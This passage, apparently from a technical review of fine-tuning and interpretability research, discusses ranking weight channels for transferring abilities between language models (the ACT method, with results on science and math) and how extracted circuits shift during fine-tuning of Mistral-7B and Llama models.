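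weight difference = √(sum of squared differences in the row)

For math and science questions in English and Arabic, the two rankings shared only 3.8% to 5.6% of their top 1% of channels, compared with 1% by chance. The toy model suggests that the overlap should be low.

The overlap isn't always this low. For the same pair of models, it ranged from 2.7% to 21.7% across 11 languages, and for a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B it reached 36%. Neither ranking measures an effect on the answer, so the two rankings don't represent a circuit and a grafting region. Both models in the comparison are also specialized, so the difference between their weights isn't either model's update from the pretrained weights.

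The activation ranking seems to follow language more than subject. English math and English science shared 68% of their top channels, while English math and Arabic math shared 25%. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar contrast in single neurons between languages and school subjects.

Jin and colleagues used the activation ranking to move abilities between models. They wanted to improve the math model's science answers in nine languages without harming its math in English and Chinese. Their method, activation-guided channel-wise ability transfer (ACT), takes the top 1% of channels for each language and moves the corresponding rows part of the way toward the general model:

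new row = math model's row + 0.4 × (general model's row − math model's row)

Together these rows contain 4.73% of the model's weights.

| Model | Science, nine languages | Math, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Math model | 12.3 | 88.2 |
| General model | 25.5 | 78.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 13.4 | 87.6 |
| TIES | 13.0 | 88.4 |
| DARE | 13.2 | 88.6 |
| ACT | 16.0 | 87.4 |

ACT closed 28% of the gap in science, more than the standard merging methods did, with little loss in math. With a larger share of the weights transferred and a short round of fine-tuning, ACT reached 19.2 in science and 85.0 in math, compared with 16.7 and 81.2 for fine-tuning without any transfer.

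These scores probably don't measure knowledge of science. The questions come from GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25. The general model did no better than that, and the math model did much worse, probably because it often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. ACT may have transferred the tendency to answer in the right format in each language. In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues merged three Llama 2 models, but the masks kept the top 90% of channels, so it provides no evidence about small regions.

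### Circuits that move during training

Several methods choose important components in the pretrained model, freeze the rest and then fine-tune. This works only if the components that matter before training still matter afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested the assumption by extracting circuits repeatedly while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured movement by how much the effect of each edge had changed:

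circuit distance = sum over edges of |effect after − effect before|

They then rescaled the total to make tasks comparable. Circuits changed on every task, even when the test used only examples the model had answered correctly before training. Attention components usually changed more than feed-forward ones. On arithmetic, the distances in Mistral-7B were 1.67 for attention and 0.67 for feed-forward parts, in units of 0.00001. The exception was a task about gendered pronouns, with 0.89 for attention and 0.95 for feed-forward parts. Part of the usual difference may arise because the formula is a sum and a model has many more attention heads than feed-forward blocks.

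Next, they trained only 800 components of Mistral-7B, chosen from its circuit before training, and compared this with training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward parts. The models had to learn arithmetic while keeping their accuracy on a set of science questions. Both restricted versions did better than full fine-tuning, but the circuit's components did no better than the random ones. Choosing by circuit began to help only when they trained between 3,000 and 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total.

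This is a reason to be cautious about relying on an old circuit, but Chen and colleagues report that arithmetic accuracy didn't rise above its starting level in this experiment. Elsewhere they report a gain of 33 points on the same task. If the models learned little here, the comparison can't show much about where a new skill should go.

They suggest that choosing components in advance works better for factual knowledge, which depends more on the slower-moving feed-forward blocks. In a test of making the model forget biology facts, the forgetting score was 0.736 with components chosen by circuit, 0.716 with random components and 0.685 with full training. This ordering fits their explanation, but the advantage over random components is small.

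The timing of the search seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues took the circuit from an already fine-tuned model, returned to the original weights and trained only that circuit's components. The results on arithmetic were clearly better than with the circuit found before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also chose their LoRA layers after a first round of fine-tuning. Grafting likewise avoids searching too early, because the search for a region begins only once the fine-tuned weights exist.

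*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) also begins with a trial round of training to select a small set of attention heads, then trains only vectors added to their outputs. Heads selected for the task worked better than heads selected for a different task, so the choice of heads carried some information about the task. However, ordinary fine-tuning might not have changed those heads' weights.
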